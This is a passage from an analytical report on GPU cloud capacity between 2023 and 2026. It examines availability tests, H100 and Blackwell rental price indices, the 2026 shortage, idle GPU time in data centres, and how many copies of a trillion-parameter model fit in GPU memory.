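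Combining the results of several tests can overstate capacity by counting the same GPUs twice. Two teams that each find 16 free H100s in the same zone, an hour apart, may have found the same 16. One physical server might appear as eight single-GPU machines in one test and as one eight-GPU machine in another. If both teams test at the same time, each may cause some of the other's requests to be refused. In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim and colleagues kept within the providers' limits on the number of requests, but they recommend checking whether much larger tests would change the availability being measured.

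Some GPUs that a test finds available can't run a large model. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that small H100 machines are easy to get but have too little bandwidth between them to be practical for distributed training. The 16 machines in each of Li and colleagues' zones would have an assembly share of zero for a model that needs eight tightly linked GPUs, even if all 16 were available.

Scattered supply is a problem on marketplaces too. Vast.ai lists the GPUs available from many owners, so they can be counted without sending requests. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) tracked how many A100s were available and rented there every half hour for 10 days. The marketplace often had few GPUs suitable for adapting a language model in any one area, regardless of how many it listed in total.

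A GPU can also be free for too short a time to be useful. In *SkyNomad*, some zones could typically supply all 16 machines without interruption for less than an hour, and others for more than 20 hours. Loading a model uses up part of that time. Mao and colleagues needed 183 seconds to start a machine and load a small model with 7 billion parameters, which is longer than the two-minute notice AWS gives before taking a machine back. In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting a job took about six minutes. At that rate, a machine that lasts 20 minutes would do about 14 minutes of work and one that lasts five minutes would do none, but an availability trace could count both as successes.

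The newest chips have the least evidence. *ShuntServe* appears to be the only published test that includes a Blackwell GPU, and there seems to be none for the H200. Later research still relies on older data. *FaaSpot* (October 2026) simulates withdrawals using two-week traces that an earlier project collected. Google doesn't release availability traces. Without newer tests, evidence about the rest of 2026 has to come from rental prices and providers' sold-out notices.

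## Reading rental prices and sold-out notices, 2023 to 2026

Rental prices cover much more of the market than request tests do, and the records go back to 2023. But a request test counts the GPUs a customer could get at one moment, whereas a price only shows what customers pay or providers ask. The number of unsold GPUs has to be inferred from prices, and some kinds of price are better for this than others.

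### What a price can reveal

A provider pays most of the cost of a GPU whether or not anyone rents it. A provider with many unrented GPUs therefore has good reason to lower its price until customers rent them, so a price that stays high for months suggests that few are unrented.

This reasoning works poorly for on-demand capacity, because providers seldom change their hourly prices. SemiAnalysis describes providers as setting a price and letting occupancy vary, then cutting the price if too many GPUs stay unrented or raising it once all are taken. Suppose a provider offers 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour and rents out 700 in June, 850 in July and 990 in August. The number of unrented GPUs falls from 300 to 10 while the price stays at $3. If the provider then raises the price to $3.50 in September, someone watching only the price will notice the shortage a month late.

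Actual posted prices move in similar steps. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that AWS cut its H100 price by 44% in June 2025 and that Lambda raised its own from $2.99 to at least $3.99 in early 2026.

One-year contracts respond sooner because buyer and seller negotiate a new price for each one. SemiAnalysis considers them the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, since they attract both ordinary customers and overflow demand from the largest buyers.

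### How the price indices work

SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 prices. For one-year contracts, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Its other series is an hourly average of prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers. According to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, this average gives hyperscalers more weight than other sellers and excludes implausible jumps. For the H100 only, it also includes the contract survey.

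Silicon Data, a New York company, started a daily H100 index in May 2025. Silicon Data (2025) said it used 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusted for differences between H100 machines. Ornn, a start-up, bases its indexes on completed transactions, according to *Backing Ornn* by Galaxy, one of Ornn's investors. Innermost Loop, a newsletter whose author helped create Ornn, adds that Ornn has a separate index for each type of GPU.

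None of these prices shows how many GPUs are unsold. Ornn's price index is based on transactions, so it leaves out GPUs that nobody rents. An index of advertised prices may include them, but it may also include machines that have already sold out. Ornn's separate occupancy figures are more useful here because they give the share of listed capacity that is rented at the on-demand providers it tracks.

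All three companies sell data. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals, and Ornn brokers short-term ones, so both could gain if customers believe GPUs are hard to find. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, led Ornn's $33 million seed round. Silicon Data doesn't broker GPUs, but AIM Research's *Silicon Data's Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable* names two trading firms, DRW and Jump, as its lead investors. Exchanges plan to offer futures (contracts that settle against a later price) based on Ornn's and Silicon Data's indices. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but a price rise is more convincing when two of the companies report it separately.

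### The 2023 shortage and the slack that followed

SemiAnalysis' price history gives the longest public view of the H100. All prices are in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | no figure | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
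| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoints of the last column are $1.70 for October 2025 and $2.35 for March 2026. SemiAnalysis gives the same two figures for one-year contracts in its spring report, which confirms the column's label. It earlier published the same monthly values for the composite under the name "Spot Selected Index".

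During the 2023 shortage, Microsoft and Google had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands, and Amazon was close to running out, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (August 2023), an essay based partly on conversations with cloud executives and researchers. An anonymous source said that Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs. The essay includes a guess that buyers might want 432,000 H100s in total, with the caveat that some were counted twice, once for a cloud company and again for its customer. Nvidia raised its prices somewhat, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, and mostly chose which customers would get the chips.

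Customers who rented by the hour paid the most. Cheah recalls in the 2024 essay *$2 H100s* that H100s rented for $8 an hour in 2023. A one-year contract in the second half of that year cost about $3 an hour. The composite was then 2.2 times the one-year price, but only 1.2 times that price in the shortage of March 2026, so the gap between the two prices is a poor measure of how severe a shortage is.

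One-year rental prices fell by 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025. Silicon Data's index also fell, from $3.06 to an average of $2.36 in June 2025, according to AI CERTs. Falling prices don't prove that GPUs were unsold, because an H100 also loses value when newer chips do the same work more cheaply, even if every H100 is rented.

The direct evidence of unsold GPUs comes from people in the market. In an essay published by Latent Space, Cheah, whose company runs open models for customers, counted seven resale markets that offered H100s for less than $2. He wrote of a "current oversupply" and advised most companies to rent H100s instead of buying them. SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025 operators had much larger GPU inventories, and that neoclouds competed on price to keep them occupied. It also found that customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and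 February 2026, so some GPUs must still have been unsold at the end of 2025. Neither source gives the number of unsold GPUs, and nobody seems to have published a count of unsold H100s for 2024 or 2025.

Spare capacity probably differed by chip. In *Three GPU Markets, Three Volatility Regimes*, Friedman compared Ornn's prices and occupancy for the A100, H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2025. He found that the three markets behaved differently enough to make a single label such as "GPU shortage" misleading.

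### The shortage of 2026

One-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The on-demand range didn't change between October and January, and in February SemiAnalysis replaced it with a sold-out notice. The composite stayed within four cents throughout those months, so it didn't signal the shortage.

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to coding agents, image and video generation, and open models. Supply also grew more slowly than planned. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and customers were competing for spot B200s on AWS at $14 an hour each.

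Prices also rose in China, though perhaps less steeply. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese media sources who thought 40% was too high an estimate of the increase. One source gave typical prices of 50,000–60,000 yuan before the increase and 80,000–90,000 yuan after it. That would be a rise of about 55%, but the later figure includes the cost of the rack.

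SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, yet other measurements from that spring found some available. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) puts A100 occupancy at 74% on 1 March, so about a quarter of the listed A100s were unrented. Jeong and colleagues also found spot H100s in one AWS region some of the time that month. In early May, CCIR's *Availability Observatory* (2026), which uses an aggregator covering 19 clouds, showed 48 of 292 combinations of chip and region as available, but it didn't give the number of GPUs in each listing. The sold-out notice was probably accurate for a buyer who wanted a cluster of recent chips, but it doesn't mean that every GPU was rented.

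Ornn's A100 figures also show how quickly unsold capacity can shrink. Between March and 1 September, occupancy rose from 74% to 90%, while listed capacity grew by 13%. The number of unsold A100s therefore fell by more than half, from 26 to about 11 for every 100 listed in March, but the spot price rose by only 20%.

The A100 is too old to count as a high-end GPU in this estimate. The unsold share of newer chips was probably smaller, since their prices rose faster, but Ornn's paper gives no occupancy figures for them.

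In the spring, short-term prices rose much more abruptly than the A100's price did. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the cost of renting a Blackwell GPU had doubled since February and that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a month. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) describes H100 prices later falling. Price changes this large within a few weeks may come from a small number of rentals, so they are weak evidence about the whole fleet.

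### Checking the October figures

In October 2026, a16z said that rental prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. According to Asianet Newsable, a16z took these figures from Ornn, so they aren't independent of Ornn's index, in which a16z has a financial interest. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* describes the index as a benchmark that the market has begun to trust.

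The H100 figure looks plausible because another publisher, SemiAnalysis, found an increase of similar size. The one-year rental price it reports rose by about 35% between January and April, from a midpoint of $1.78 to $2.40. The exact match is a coincidence, since this is a different kind of rental over a shorter period.

The other two are harder to check. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, and that its premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200 must have risen from $2.03 to $3.15. If January prices had been the same as those in early March, a16z's percentages would put the October prices at about $5.10 for the B200 and $5.30 for the H200. It would be strange for the H200 to cost more, since it is the older, slower chip. The B200 price was probably higher in January than in March, so the spring figures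 can't confirm the 120% increase.

Silicon Data's index supports the general level of B200 prices. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide, gave a price of about $5.30 in June, close to Ornn's April figure, but no price for January. There is good evidence that Blackwell rents rose steeply in 2026, although the exact increases of 120% and 160% come only from Ornn.

### Why B200 prices differ so widely

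B200 prices vary partly because the market rose during the year, but they also differ widely between providers on a single day. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), a little-known index, divides providers into three tiers. On 5 May, its B200 rates were $11.30 in the top tier and about $6 in the other two.

Providers renting out the same chip differ in their service guarantees, payment terms and how quickly they replace faulty hardware, according to Akamai's *Preços das GPUs*, a cloud vendor's video. A cheap "bare metal" rental leaves the customer to monitor and manage the machines. But better service doesn't explain all of the difference in price. CCIR's top-tier B200 rate had been $8.60 two days earlier, and a 31% rise in that time suggests that a few providers' prices can change the rate substantially.

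Price trackers can also report different prices from the same listings. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* shows the lowest listing, which was $3.06 for a B200 in early September. The same page listed an H100 at $0.158 an hour, far below any normal price, so the lowest listing may be an error or an offer that few people could use. GPU Markets' *Methodology* describes a median of advertised prices. GPU Markets (2026) found that this median had fallen by 28% for the B200 over the six months to mid-April, although Ornn's transaction price roughly doubled between early March and late April. The periods differ, but advertised prices can also mislead in a shortage because the machines may no longer be available.

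EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the highest recent figure, $9.52 on 28 November. It calls this an "implied" price but doesn't name the publisher or explain the calculation. Adding it to Ornn's series would suggest that the price had nearly doubled since late April, which may not be true.

| Date in 2026 | B200 price per GPU-hour | What it measures | Source |
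|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | $14.00 | AWS spot capacity | SemiAnalysis |
| April | $3.68 | Composite of prices from many sellers | SemiAnalysis |
| Late April | $4.95 | Ornn's transaction index | Tunguz |
| 5 May | $5.98 to $11.30 | Rates for three tiers of provider | CCIR |
| June | about $5.30 | Silicon Data's neocloud index | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
| Early September | $3.06 | Lowest listing | GPUTable |
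| 28 November | $9.52 | "Implied" price, method not stated | EconoTimes |

The price also depends on the length of the contract. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (4 December 2026) describes separate series for spot, one-year and two-year rentals, but doesn't give dollar prices. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily prices for four Nvidia GPUs in the United States, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible rental. These figures should make comparisons easier, but they won't show how many GPUs are unsold.

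### The market from October to December 2026

H100 rental prices in the last quarter were firm but not extreme. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% from 30 days earlier. The median advertised price that week, based on 36 listings, was $3.53, 29% above the index.

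In the November data from EconoTimes, the H100 was at $2.95 and the H200 at $6.88, after a rise of nearly 15% in one week. The B300 had fallen by 5.7% to $10.85. EconoTimes suggests this may be because buyers expected more B300s to become available.

Even so, some AI start-ups were trying to sublet GPUs, and Asian providers were looking for American customers. This can happen while prices are high, because the GPUs may be in the wrong place or come with terms that most buyers won't accept. But these offers make it unsafe to assume that the spring's sold-out notices still applied in December.

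There seems to be no public occupancy figure for high-end GPUs in that quarter. The closest substitute is Ornn's September figure for the A100, which was 10% unsold. If the same share applied to the 0.9 million H100-equivalents that may be in short-term rental at the end of 2026, about 90,000 would be unsold. Applying it to the low and high estimates of that segment's size would give 10,000 to 290,000. The true number could be lower still if customers rented the newer chips first.

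### Whether AI infrastructure is overbuilt

Investors' doubts about AI spending grew in October 2026, and neocloud shares fell particularly hard. Rental prices are strong evidence that GPUs are not overbuilt, if "overbuilt" means that large numbers of them have no customers. Owners with many idle GPUs would be cutting their prices, but even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. a16z also compared rents with a steady decline to zero over six years, and the rent for every GPU it tracked was at least 9% above that line.

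Today's prices are much weaker evidence about whether GPU owners will earn back their investment. The H100 was scarce in 2023, but its one-year rental price fell by 44% over roughly the next two years. Newcomer spoke to two investors who had turned down deals in the sector because they weren't sure the shortage would last. SemiAnalysis notes that some of the demand comes from AI companies spending money raised from investors. That demand could shrink if the funding did.

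Ornn estimated in August that a one-year B200 contract cost 98% as much per hour as a one-month rental, and a five-year contract 54% as much. These prices suggest that its analysts expected the shortage to last at least a year and rents to fall sharply afterwards. But they are estimates rather than binding offers, and providers may accept less on a long contract because it reduces their risk.

The two sides also disagree about how long GPUs remain useful. Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of Lambda, says people who expected owners to discard GPUs after five years have been completely wrong. Lambda rents out GPUs, so it benefits if customers and lenders believe him. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* accepts that older chips have held their rental value unusually well, but questions whether he gives the industry too much credit for it.

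High prices are also weak evidence that customers use the GPUs they rent. In the earlier example, the provider would receive the same rent whether customers used 300 or 900 of their 950 contracted GPUs. A shortage can even increase idle capacity, because customers may keep GPUs they aren't using if they might not be able to get them back. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand customers in the spring kept their machines despite price increases. These customers may have been using the machines constantly, or holding some in case they needed them later. At $2.35 an hour, keeping 64 H100s for a year costs about $1.3 million, which a well-funded company might pay to avoid running short.

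Higher prices also increase the income customers give up by leaving GPUs idle. A customer who signed a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and sublet the GPUs at $2.35 in March would make $0.65 per GPU-hour, before other costs. Some idle capacity should therefore return to the market when prices rise, if the contract allows subletting and the customer doesn't expect to need the GPUs soon.

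## Measuring how much rented GPU time sits idle

Rental prices and request tests don't show how customers use the GPUs they already have. Measuring that requires records from inside data centres, which few operators have published. The clearest public record covers one Chinese company's fleet on one day, when average load was about a fifth below peak. The spare capacity was mostly at night, and the company used it for its own research.

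### Why customers hold more GPUs than they use

Requests to a running model arrive unevenly, even within a minute. *The future of AI needs more flexible GPU capacity* (2024), a blog post from Modal, which sells GPU time by usage, describes a service that gets an average of one request a second, each occupying a GPU for 10 seconds. The service needs 10 GPUs on average, but Modal recommends 12 to 15. The extra GPUs handle bursts of requests. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, and the service would need more than 12 GPUs about 21% of the time and more than 15 about 5% of the time. With 15 GPUs, a third of the GPU time is idle.

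The margin needed for random variation shrinks proportionally as a fleet grows. A service that needs 1,000 GPUs on average would need more than about 1,050 only 5% of the time, so it can manage with 5% extra capacity, compared with 50% for the small service. The daily cycle doesn't shrink this way, because most users in a region are awake at the same hours. Large fleets therefore have spare GPU time mainly because demand differs between day and night.

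Operators also have to add GPUs before demand surges, because a large model takes time to start and users would otherwise have to wait. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with data from Microsoft and presents a system, SageServe, to manage it. The paper reports that loading a different model onto a machine takes about 10 minutes if the weights are stored in the same region and about two hours if they are in another.

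Some of the extra GPUs are a reserve against hardware failure. SageServe, for example, keeps at least two instances of every model. In a one-day simulation, two small models received so few requests that they stayed at this minimum all day. Each of these models needed four instances, or 32 GPUs, when the operator kept separate pools for urgent and non-urgent work, and two instances, or 16 GPUs, when the pools were combined.

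A research team may use its GPUs heavily during a training run and then leave them idle while it studies the results. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) puts average use below 30% when each academic researcher has a dedicated machine, but this figure is a planning assumption, not a measurement.

A team could give up its GPUs between experiments, but only if it expects to get them back. During the 2026 shortage, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing some H100 contracts for another four years. Teams inside one company face the same problem. *FlexPipe* (2025), a study of running language models on crowded clusters, found that other jobs immediately take any GPUs a service releases. Operators therefore tend to keep about 75% of their past peak capacity always running and add the other 25% as needed.

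Alibaba has tried to reduce this kind of hoarding. Its high-priority users can temporarily give up GPUs while keeping their software in place, then reclaim the GPUs when they need them (Zhang and Liao, 2026, *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*).

### Three measures of utilisation

The provider from the earlier example, with 950 of its 1,000 GPUs under contract and 600 busy on average, could truthfully report utilisation of 95%, 60% or 35%. The last figure assumes that the 600 busy GPUs perform 35% of the arithmetic they could perform at full speed. (The customers' own figure was 63% because it divided the same 600 by the 950 GPUs they held.)

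| Measure | Calculation | Score | What makes up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs allocated | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 50 unsold GPUs |
| GPU time busy | 600 of 1,000, on average | 60% | 50 unsold GPUs and 350 idle ones |
| Peak arithmetic achieved | 35 of every 100 possible operations on busy GPUs | 35% | Mostly time spent waiting for data |

If 95% of a provider's 1,000 GPUs are rented, a new customer could rent the other 50. If only 60% are in use on average, another 350 are idle, but only their holders can decide to use them. A GPU running at 35% of its peak arithmetic rate is still occupied, because the model stays in memory while the GPU waits for data, leaving no room for a second large model. A training run can occupy every GPU in a cluster for weeks at that rate.

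Counting the other 65% as spare capacity would add 390 GPUs that nobody could use. Better software might raise the 35% figure, but the estimate includes that gain in the number of copies per GPU.

Published figures don't always fit these three measures. *FlexPipe* reports an average "subscription rate" of 216%. The rate can exceed 100% because operators can promise the same GPU to more than one job, and a rate that high doesn't mean that every GPU is busy.

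Other studies measure how much GPU memory is in use. *Harvest* (2026) compares several of them. In one large cloud provider's cluster for running models, average memory use over two weeks was 43%. In Kalos, a cluster for developing language models, half the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory. Free memory may leave room for a small model or more streams of work, but a GPU with half its memory empty can still be busy all the time.

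### What the cluster records show

Older records show that shared clusters often had idle GPUs. A review that Zhang and Liao cite reports typical utilisation of 25% to 50% at Alibaba, Microsoft, SenseTime and other organisations. One of the best-known datasets, Alibaba's 2020 trace, covers 6,500 GPUs on 1,800 machines. It predates ChatGPT and the large services that followed, so it is a poor guide to how companies use H100s or B200s in 2026.

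Alibaba has since released a 2026 trace. In Zhang and Liao's analysis of it, 52.7% of about 40 million job records describe jobs that received GPUs but never became ready. A job is ready once its software has loaded and started, so these jobs held GPUs without doing any useful work.

Each job counts as one record, whether it fails after a minute on one GPU or runs for a month on 512, so the records don't show that half of Alibaba's GPU time was wasted. Zhang and Liao also give a figure weighted by GPUs, 43.64%, but it comes from a replay in which they placed the recorded jobs according to a fixed rule, not from a measurement of the GPU-hours Alibaba lost. The trace is good evidence that a GPU can be allocated without doing useful work, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

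Counting the GPUs assigned to jobs also overstates how much university clusters are used. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored 319 GPUs at one university for several months. Half the jobs used less than 5% of the GPUs' processing units on average, and over 70% used less than 20% of the memory. Each job had exclusive use of its GPUs, so other jobs couldn't use the spare capacity.

Small jobs can dominate such a count while using little of the cluster's time. Suppose 90 jobs each run on one GPU for an hour and keep it busy 5% of the time, while 10 jobs each run on 64 GPUs for 10 hours and keep them busy 90% of the time. The average utilisation per job is 13.5%, but the GPUs are busy 89% of the time because the large jobs account for nearly all the GPU-hours.

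*SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Large jobs there kept their GPUs busy, while small ones spent most of their time below 20% utilisation. An AI laboratory that trains large models therefore probably has a lower idle share than a university's job statistics suggest. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), another academic study, says its average isn't meant to represent industry fleets.

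The lowest published figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud costs. According to Zhang and Liao, its survey of more than 23,000 business clusters found average GPU utilisation of only 5%. The clusters all ran Kubernetes, a common program for assigning work to machines. They probably belonged to Cast AI's customers or prospective customers, so they may have been unusually wasteful. An average across clusters could also give a company with four GPUs as much weight as one with 4,000. The survey may describe ordinary businesses fairly well, but most high-end GPUs belong to or serve much larger operators.

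Modal claims that large clusters often have real utilisation below 50%. It bases this on its own conversations and other people's experience, but doesn't give a sample or say which measure of utilisation it means. Modal benefits if customers think fixed reservations are wasteful, so its claim adds little to the cluster records.

### The daily cycle

Suppose a company sizes its fleet for a peak demand of 100 units, and demand averages 75 units over the day. The fleet provides 2,400 unit-hours a day, and users need 1,800 of them. The other 600, a quarter of the total, are free, but none of them are at the peak.

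How useful those hours are depends on how long the new work needs to run without a break. If demand rises and falls smoothly between 50 and 100 units, the free capacity looks like this:

| Uninterrupted hours needed each day | Units free throughout |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5 |
| 12 | 25 |
| 16 | 12.5 |
| 24 | 0 |

A job of fixed size can use only about half of the free time. For example, a job that runs on 25 units for 12 hours uses 300 of the 600 free unit-hours. A long queue of small jobs could use nearly all of the free time, because the operator can start more jobs as demand falls and stop them as it rises.

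DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures for one day, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. The number of servers running its V3 and R1 models peaked at 278 and averaged 226.75, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The average was 82% of the peak, so on average 18% of the peak capacity, or about 51 servers with 410 GPUs, was free for other uses.

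DeepSeek used all its servers to answer requests at busy times and moved some of them to research and training at night, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*. The 18% therefore measures how much the serving load fell, and truly idle time could have been close to zero. The fleet was also small by the standards of the largest laboratories. At its peak it had 2,224 GPUs, slightly more than the 2,048 on which DeepSeek trained V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

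The figures count servers assigned to the service, so they are closer to the allocation measure than to a measure of busy time. DeepSeek also gave processing speeds per server, but these don't show how much spare capacity the servers had. Dividing the day's 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens by those speeds gives about 227 servers, almost exactly the average number in use. The speeds therefore seem to be averages for the day, and the servers may have been able to work faster.

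Microsoft's traffic followed a similar pattern. In *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, Jaiswal and colleagues examined a week of requests from November 2024, covering four models in three American regions. Interactive requests, such as those from chatbots and coding assistants, rose and fell every day. Batch requests, such as overnight document summaries, were fewer and stayed steady. The later version of the paper identifies the source as Office 365, which made over 10 million requests a day.

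At quiet times, Microsoft could release up to 25% of the instances in a region for spot use. That was the peak, so the average over the day must have been lower. The study also reports an unrelated saving of up to 25% in GPU-hours, which comes from a simulation on A100s.

The simulation compared ways of running Llama 2 70B on a busy day. The standard method, which added instances after demand had filled much of the existing instances' memory and released them when use fell, needed 302 instance-hours. Methods that forecast the next hour's demand needed 227 to 248, or 18–25% fewer. The method that saved the most also made responses slightly slower. An operator that already forecasts demand well would save less.

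Both records are old for such a fast-changing market, and the cycle may have become shallower since. SemiAnalysis notes that the AI agents behind much of the new demand work continuously through many steps. An agent started in the evening can keep a GPU busy overnight. No large operator seems to have published a daily load curve for 2026.

### How operators fill the gaps

Batch work is the easiest to move. SageServe holds non-urgent requests in a queue and releases them when interactive traffic leaves enough memory free. A request that has waited 10 hours gets the same priority as an interactive one, so it should finish within a typical 24-hour deadline. In a one-day simulation, sharing instances this way used 52 fewer instance-hours than keeping separate pools.

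Training can fill larger gaps, as it did at DeepSeek. The operator can also lower prices at quiet times to attract work that would otherwise arrive during the day. DeepSeek offered night-time discounts, and Modal proposes discounts for customers who can wait.

General-purpose clusters have two other ways to fill idle GPUs. "Backfilling" runs small jobs on free GPUs until a larger job can start, and "overcommitment" assigns a GPU more work than its unreserved capacity allows. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) argues that well-maintained clusters always use both to some degree, but finds that average GPU use still never gets close to 100%.

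Once an operator has filled a gap with batch work or training, those GPUs are displaceable and no longer idle.

### How much an owner could recover

Suppose an AI company controls 100,000 GPUs and uses 60,000 of them to serve models. If average demand is 80% of the peak, about 12,000 of those GPUs are idle on average. With a smooth daily cycle, the number idle would range from zero at the busiest time to about 24,000 at the quietest. If batch work and training already use half of this idle capacity, the company could still put an average of 6,000 more GPUs to use, or 6% of its fleet.

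The 80% is close to DeepSeek's figure, but the other two shares are guesses. If the company used half its GPUs for serving, averaged 82% of peak load and had already filled three-quarters of the gaps, it could recover about 2%. If it used all its GPUs for serving, averaged 75% of peak load and had filled a quarter of the gaps, it could recover 19%. Idle research GPUs would add to these numbers, but the public records don't give their share of GPU-hours.

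Some companies have recovered more. Runway, which makes AI video tools, raised its GPU utilisation by over 20 percentage points after introducing software that decides when each job may start, according to Zhang and Liao. A company with many separate research teams probably has more to gain than one that already manages its GPUs as a single pool.

Some of the recovered time can't be used to run a large model, because free GPUs are often scattered. *FlexPipe* found that 78% of requests for a closely linked group of GPUs instead got an arrangement that needs less communication, because no suitable group was free. Zhang and Liao cite an earlier study of Alibaba's clusters in which some idle GPUs were on machines with no spare CPUs to support them.

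*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) shows the effect by replaying a record of real jobs. During one 90-minute period, the GPUs were 80–90% utilised under the usual scheduling methods, and the next job needed more than 30 empty servers. Enough GPUs were idle in total, but only 20 to 30 servers were completely empty, so the job had to wait.

Each of those 20 to 30 empty servers could still run a copy of a model that fits on one server. An owner can sometimes empty more servers by moving small jobs onto the same servers. *COMPASS-ABS* did this within seconds in its simulation.

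### Why an outsider can reach far less

An outsider can't move another company's jobs, delay its batch work or see which of its GPUs are free. The company has to offer the GPUs first, and it has good reasons not to. It needs the GPUs that are free at night again the next day, and those it keeps in reserve against failures are useful only if they stay available. Letting an outsider onto a private cluster also creates security and contract problems that moving the company's own work doesn't.

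Jaiswal and colleagues describe Microsoft leasing its spare instances to outside customers with a common model already loaded. Customers can use them to get more output from that model, but can't simply load a different one. Microsoft can also take an instance back, typically within a minute and at most within five, whereas loading another model takes about 10 minutes. The lease is practical for short requests but not for an agent that has to work all day.

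In the example with 100,000 GPUs, 12,000 are free on average, but an outsider who needs the same capacity around the clock can't count on any of them. An outsider who can work at night might get some, if the company chooses to rent them out. If it doesn't, the outsider can still use the company's own model at lower off-peak prices, as DeepSeek's customers did, but can't run a different model on the GPUs.

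## Converting GPUs into running copies

The last factor in the estimate, the number of copies per GPU, can vary more than any of the others. Eight GPUs might run no copies of a large model or more than a hundred, depending on their memory, how compactly the operator stores the model's numbers and how long each copy's context is.

Two limits apply to a group of linked GPUs. Its memory has to hold the weights and a KV cache for every copy, and its chips have to produce tokens fast enough for all the copies at once. The lower limit decides:

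copies per group = the smaller of (memory − weights) ÷ KV cache per copy and total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per copy

If the weights don't fit, the group can't run any copies.

### Memory for a trillion-parameter model

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in one byte. The weights then take up about 1,000 GB. Suppose also that the KV cache needs 70 KB per token and every copy has a context of 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. Each copy's cache then takes up about 18.4 GB.

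| Eight GPUs | Total memory | Left after the weights | Copies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | weights don't fit | 0 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 128 GB | 6 |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 536 GB | 29 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 71 |

Eight B200s hold nearly five times as many copies as eight H200s, although each B200 has only 36% more memory than an H200. The weights take up 1,000 GB in both cases, so all the extra memory can go to caches.

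*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found the same effect in real machines. It is SemiAnalysis' benchmark for coding agents, and it replays sessions that the company's staff recorded while using Claude Code. One of the models tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters. With this model, eight B200s had room to cache about 22 million tokens. Eight B300s, which have 50% more memory, had room for about 43 million, almost twice as many.

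The table leaves out some overheads. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 180 GB of memory for a B200 instead of 192, which would reduce the 29 copies to 23. Software also needs working memory. If it took 10%, the H200 group would have 15 GB left for caches, too little for even one copy, and the 180 GB B200s would hold 16 copies.

A model that almost fills the memory of a group of GPUs is therefore a poor match for that group. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB at half a byte per parameter. Eight 180 GB B200s have 1,440 GB, but Quilici and colleagues report that the model doesn't fit on them. They also describe Kimi K3 as similar in size to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. This comparison is an outside estimate, since AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a trillion parameters may be too few to assume for the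 most capable systems.

### Precision and context length

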